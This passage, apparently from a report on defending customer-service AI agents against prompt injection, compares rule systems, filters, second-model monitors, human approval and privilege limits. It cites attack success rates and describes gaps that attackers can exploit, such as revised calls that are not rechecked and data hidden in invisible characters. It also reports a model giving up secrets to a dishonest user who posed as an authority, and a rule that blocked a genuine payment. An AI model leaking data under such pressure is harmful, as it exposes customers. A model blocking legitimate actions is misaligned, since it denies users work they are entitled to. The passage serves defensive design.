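A defense can also reach zero successful attacks by blocking legitimate actions. In one banking task, the agent had to pay a bill, and the account number appeared only in the bill. The NOMOS rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or had paid before, so it blocked payments to both the attacker's account and the genuine one.

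### Training, filters and approval as further layers

Yu and colleagues cite a result in which 1.9% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against a version of Meta's open-weight model trained to resist injected text. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 37 attempts. Training is still worthwhile because it places no burden on the customer and reduces how often the other layers of defense have to stop an attack.

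Attackers have defeated many filters by adapting their attacks to the defence (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). David C is particularly sceptical of filters that look for known phrases, and warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. A filter can still block careless attackers and alert an employee to the rest, provided nothing important depends on it.

Ying and colleagues use a second model in a more promising way. Their AgentVisor never reads the outside text. It checks whether the tool, goal and details of each proposed tool call fit the operator's instructions, the user's request and a cleaned-up history. Attack success fell to 0.65%, and the agent completed only 1.45% fewer tasks. But they tested only hand-written attacks, not ones that a computer had optimised against the defence. When AgentVisor flags a call, the agent gets one chance to revise it, and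 the software runs the revised call without checking it again, so the shop's refund limit would have to apply to that call too.

A second model also slows the agent down. Yu and colleagues rebuilt a system in which a model reviews every call that changes a record, and conversations took 74% longer. Their own rules, which are written in code, ran in microseconds.

Human approval works best when it is rare. In *LivePI* (2026), a defence sent 8 of 899 tool calls to review during ordinary tasks and blocked one. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 tool calls a day would have about 89 to review, which one employee could manage. But the tasks weren't customer support, and an agent that mostly handles refunds would probably need more reviews.

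The approval must also cover exactly what the software does. SecureClaw ties each approval to the full request, including the recipient and the version of the document, and allows the approval to be used only once. If any part of the request changes after approval, the software refuses to act. This doesn't help when an employee approves a request they should have rejected. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even a careful reviewer can miss data hidden in invisible characters.

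### Will models become reliable enough?

David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and concludes that language models may be a bad choice for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

The opposing argument is that a company doesn't need perfection, since it already employs people whom fraudsters sometimes fool, and a model that resists nearly every attack might do better. Odersky and colleagues raise a version of this objection against their own work, and their results partly support it. Without the protective wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all 120 injection trials, but it gave up secrets in two of eleven trials with a dishonest user, who in some trials posed as someone with authority. Odersky and colleagues reply that researchers have still found working attacks on real products, and that small mistakes will add up when companies run thousands of agents with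 little supervision.

How reliable a model needs to be depends on how much harm one failure can do. Suppose one attack in 200 succeeds. If each success costs the shop at most $50, the average loss is at most 25 cents per attack, which the shop can reasonably accept. If each success exposes 50,000 customer records, the average is 250 records per attack, and a single success is a disaster. Better models therefore strengthen the case for small automatic refunds, but they don't justify giving an agent a login that can read every order.

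### Engineering work and agents that serve employees

Steps one and two are ordinary programming, but step three takes more work. TACIT needed about 1,000 lines of reusable code and a few hundred more for each kind of business. Someone also has to keep the rules up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any design that expects ordinary users to think about security policies.

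A small shop could sensibly stop after step two if its agent serves only signed-in customers, since the agent can then reach only one customer's records and a little money. Step three matters much more for agents that serve employees, because those agents often deal with many customers at once and the shop can't tie their tools to one account.

David C relays a rule that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule barely restricts a customer's agent, but an employee's agent that opened a stranger's enquiry would lose access to almost everything else. According to The Record, the person who proposed the rule admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

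Dividing the work can recover some of that ability. If the sales manager asks which of this month's 300 leads are hotels, the shop can give each lead to a separate run of a model that has no tools and can answer only yes or no. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the map-reduce pattern. Malicious text in a lead can make the answer for that lead wrong, but it can't affect the other 299 answers or send anything out. The shop pays for 300 runs, though a small, cheap model may be good enough.

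A manager who wants a summary of customer complaints needs more than a yes or no, so the model has to read many strangers' messages together and write freely. The shop can run this task without giving the model tools that send messages or edit records, and display the summary as plain text with no links or images. An attacker could still distort the summary, so the manager should check the original complaints before acting on it.
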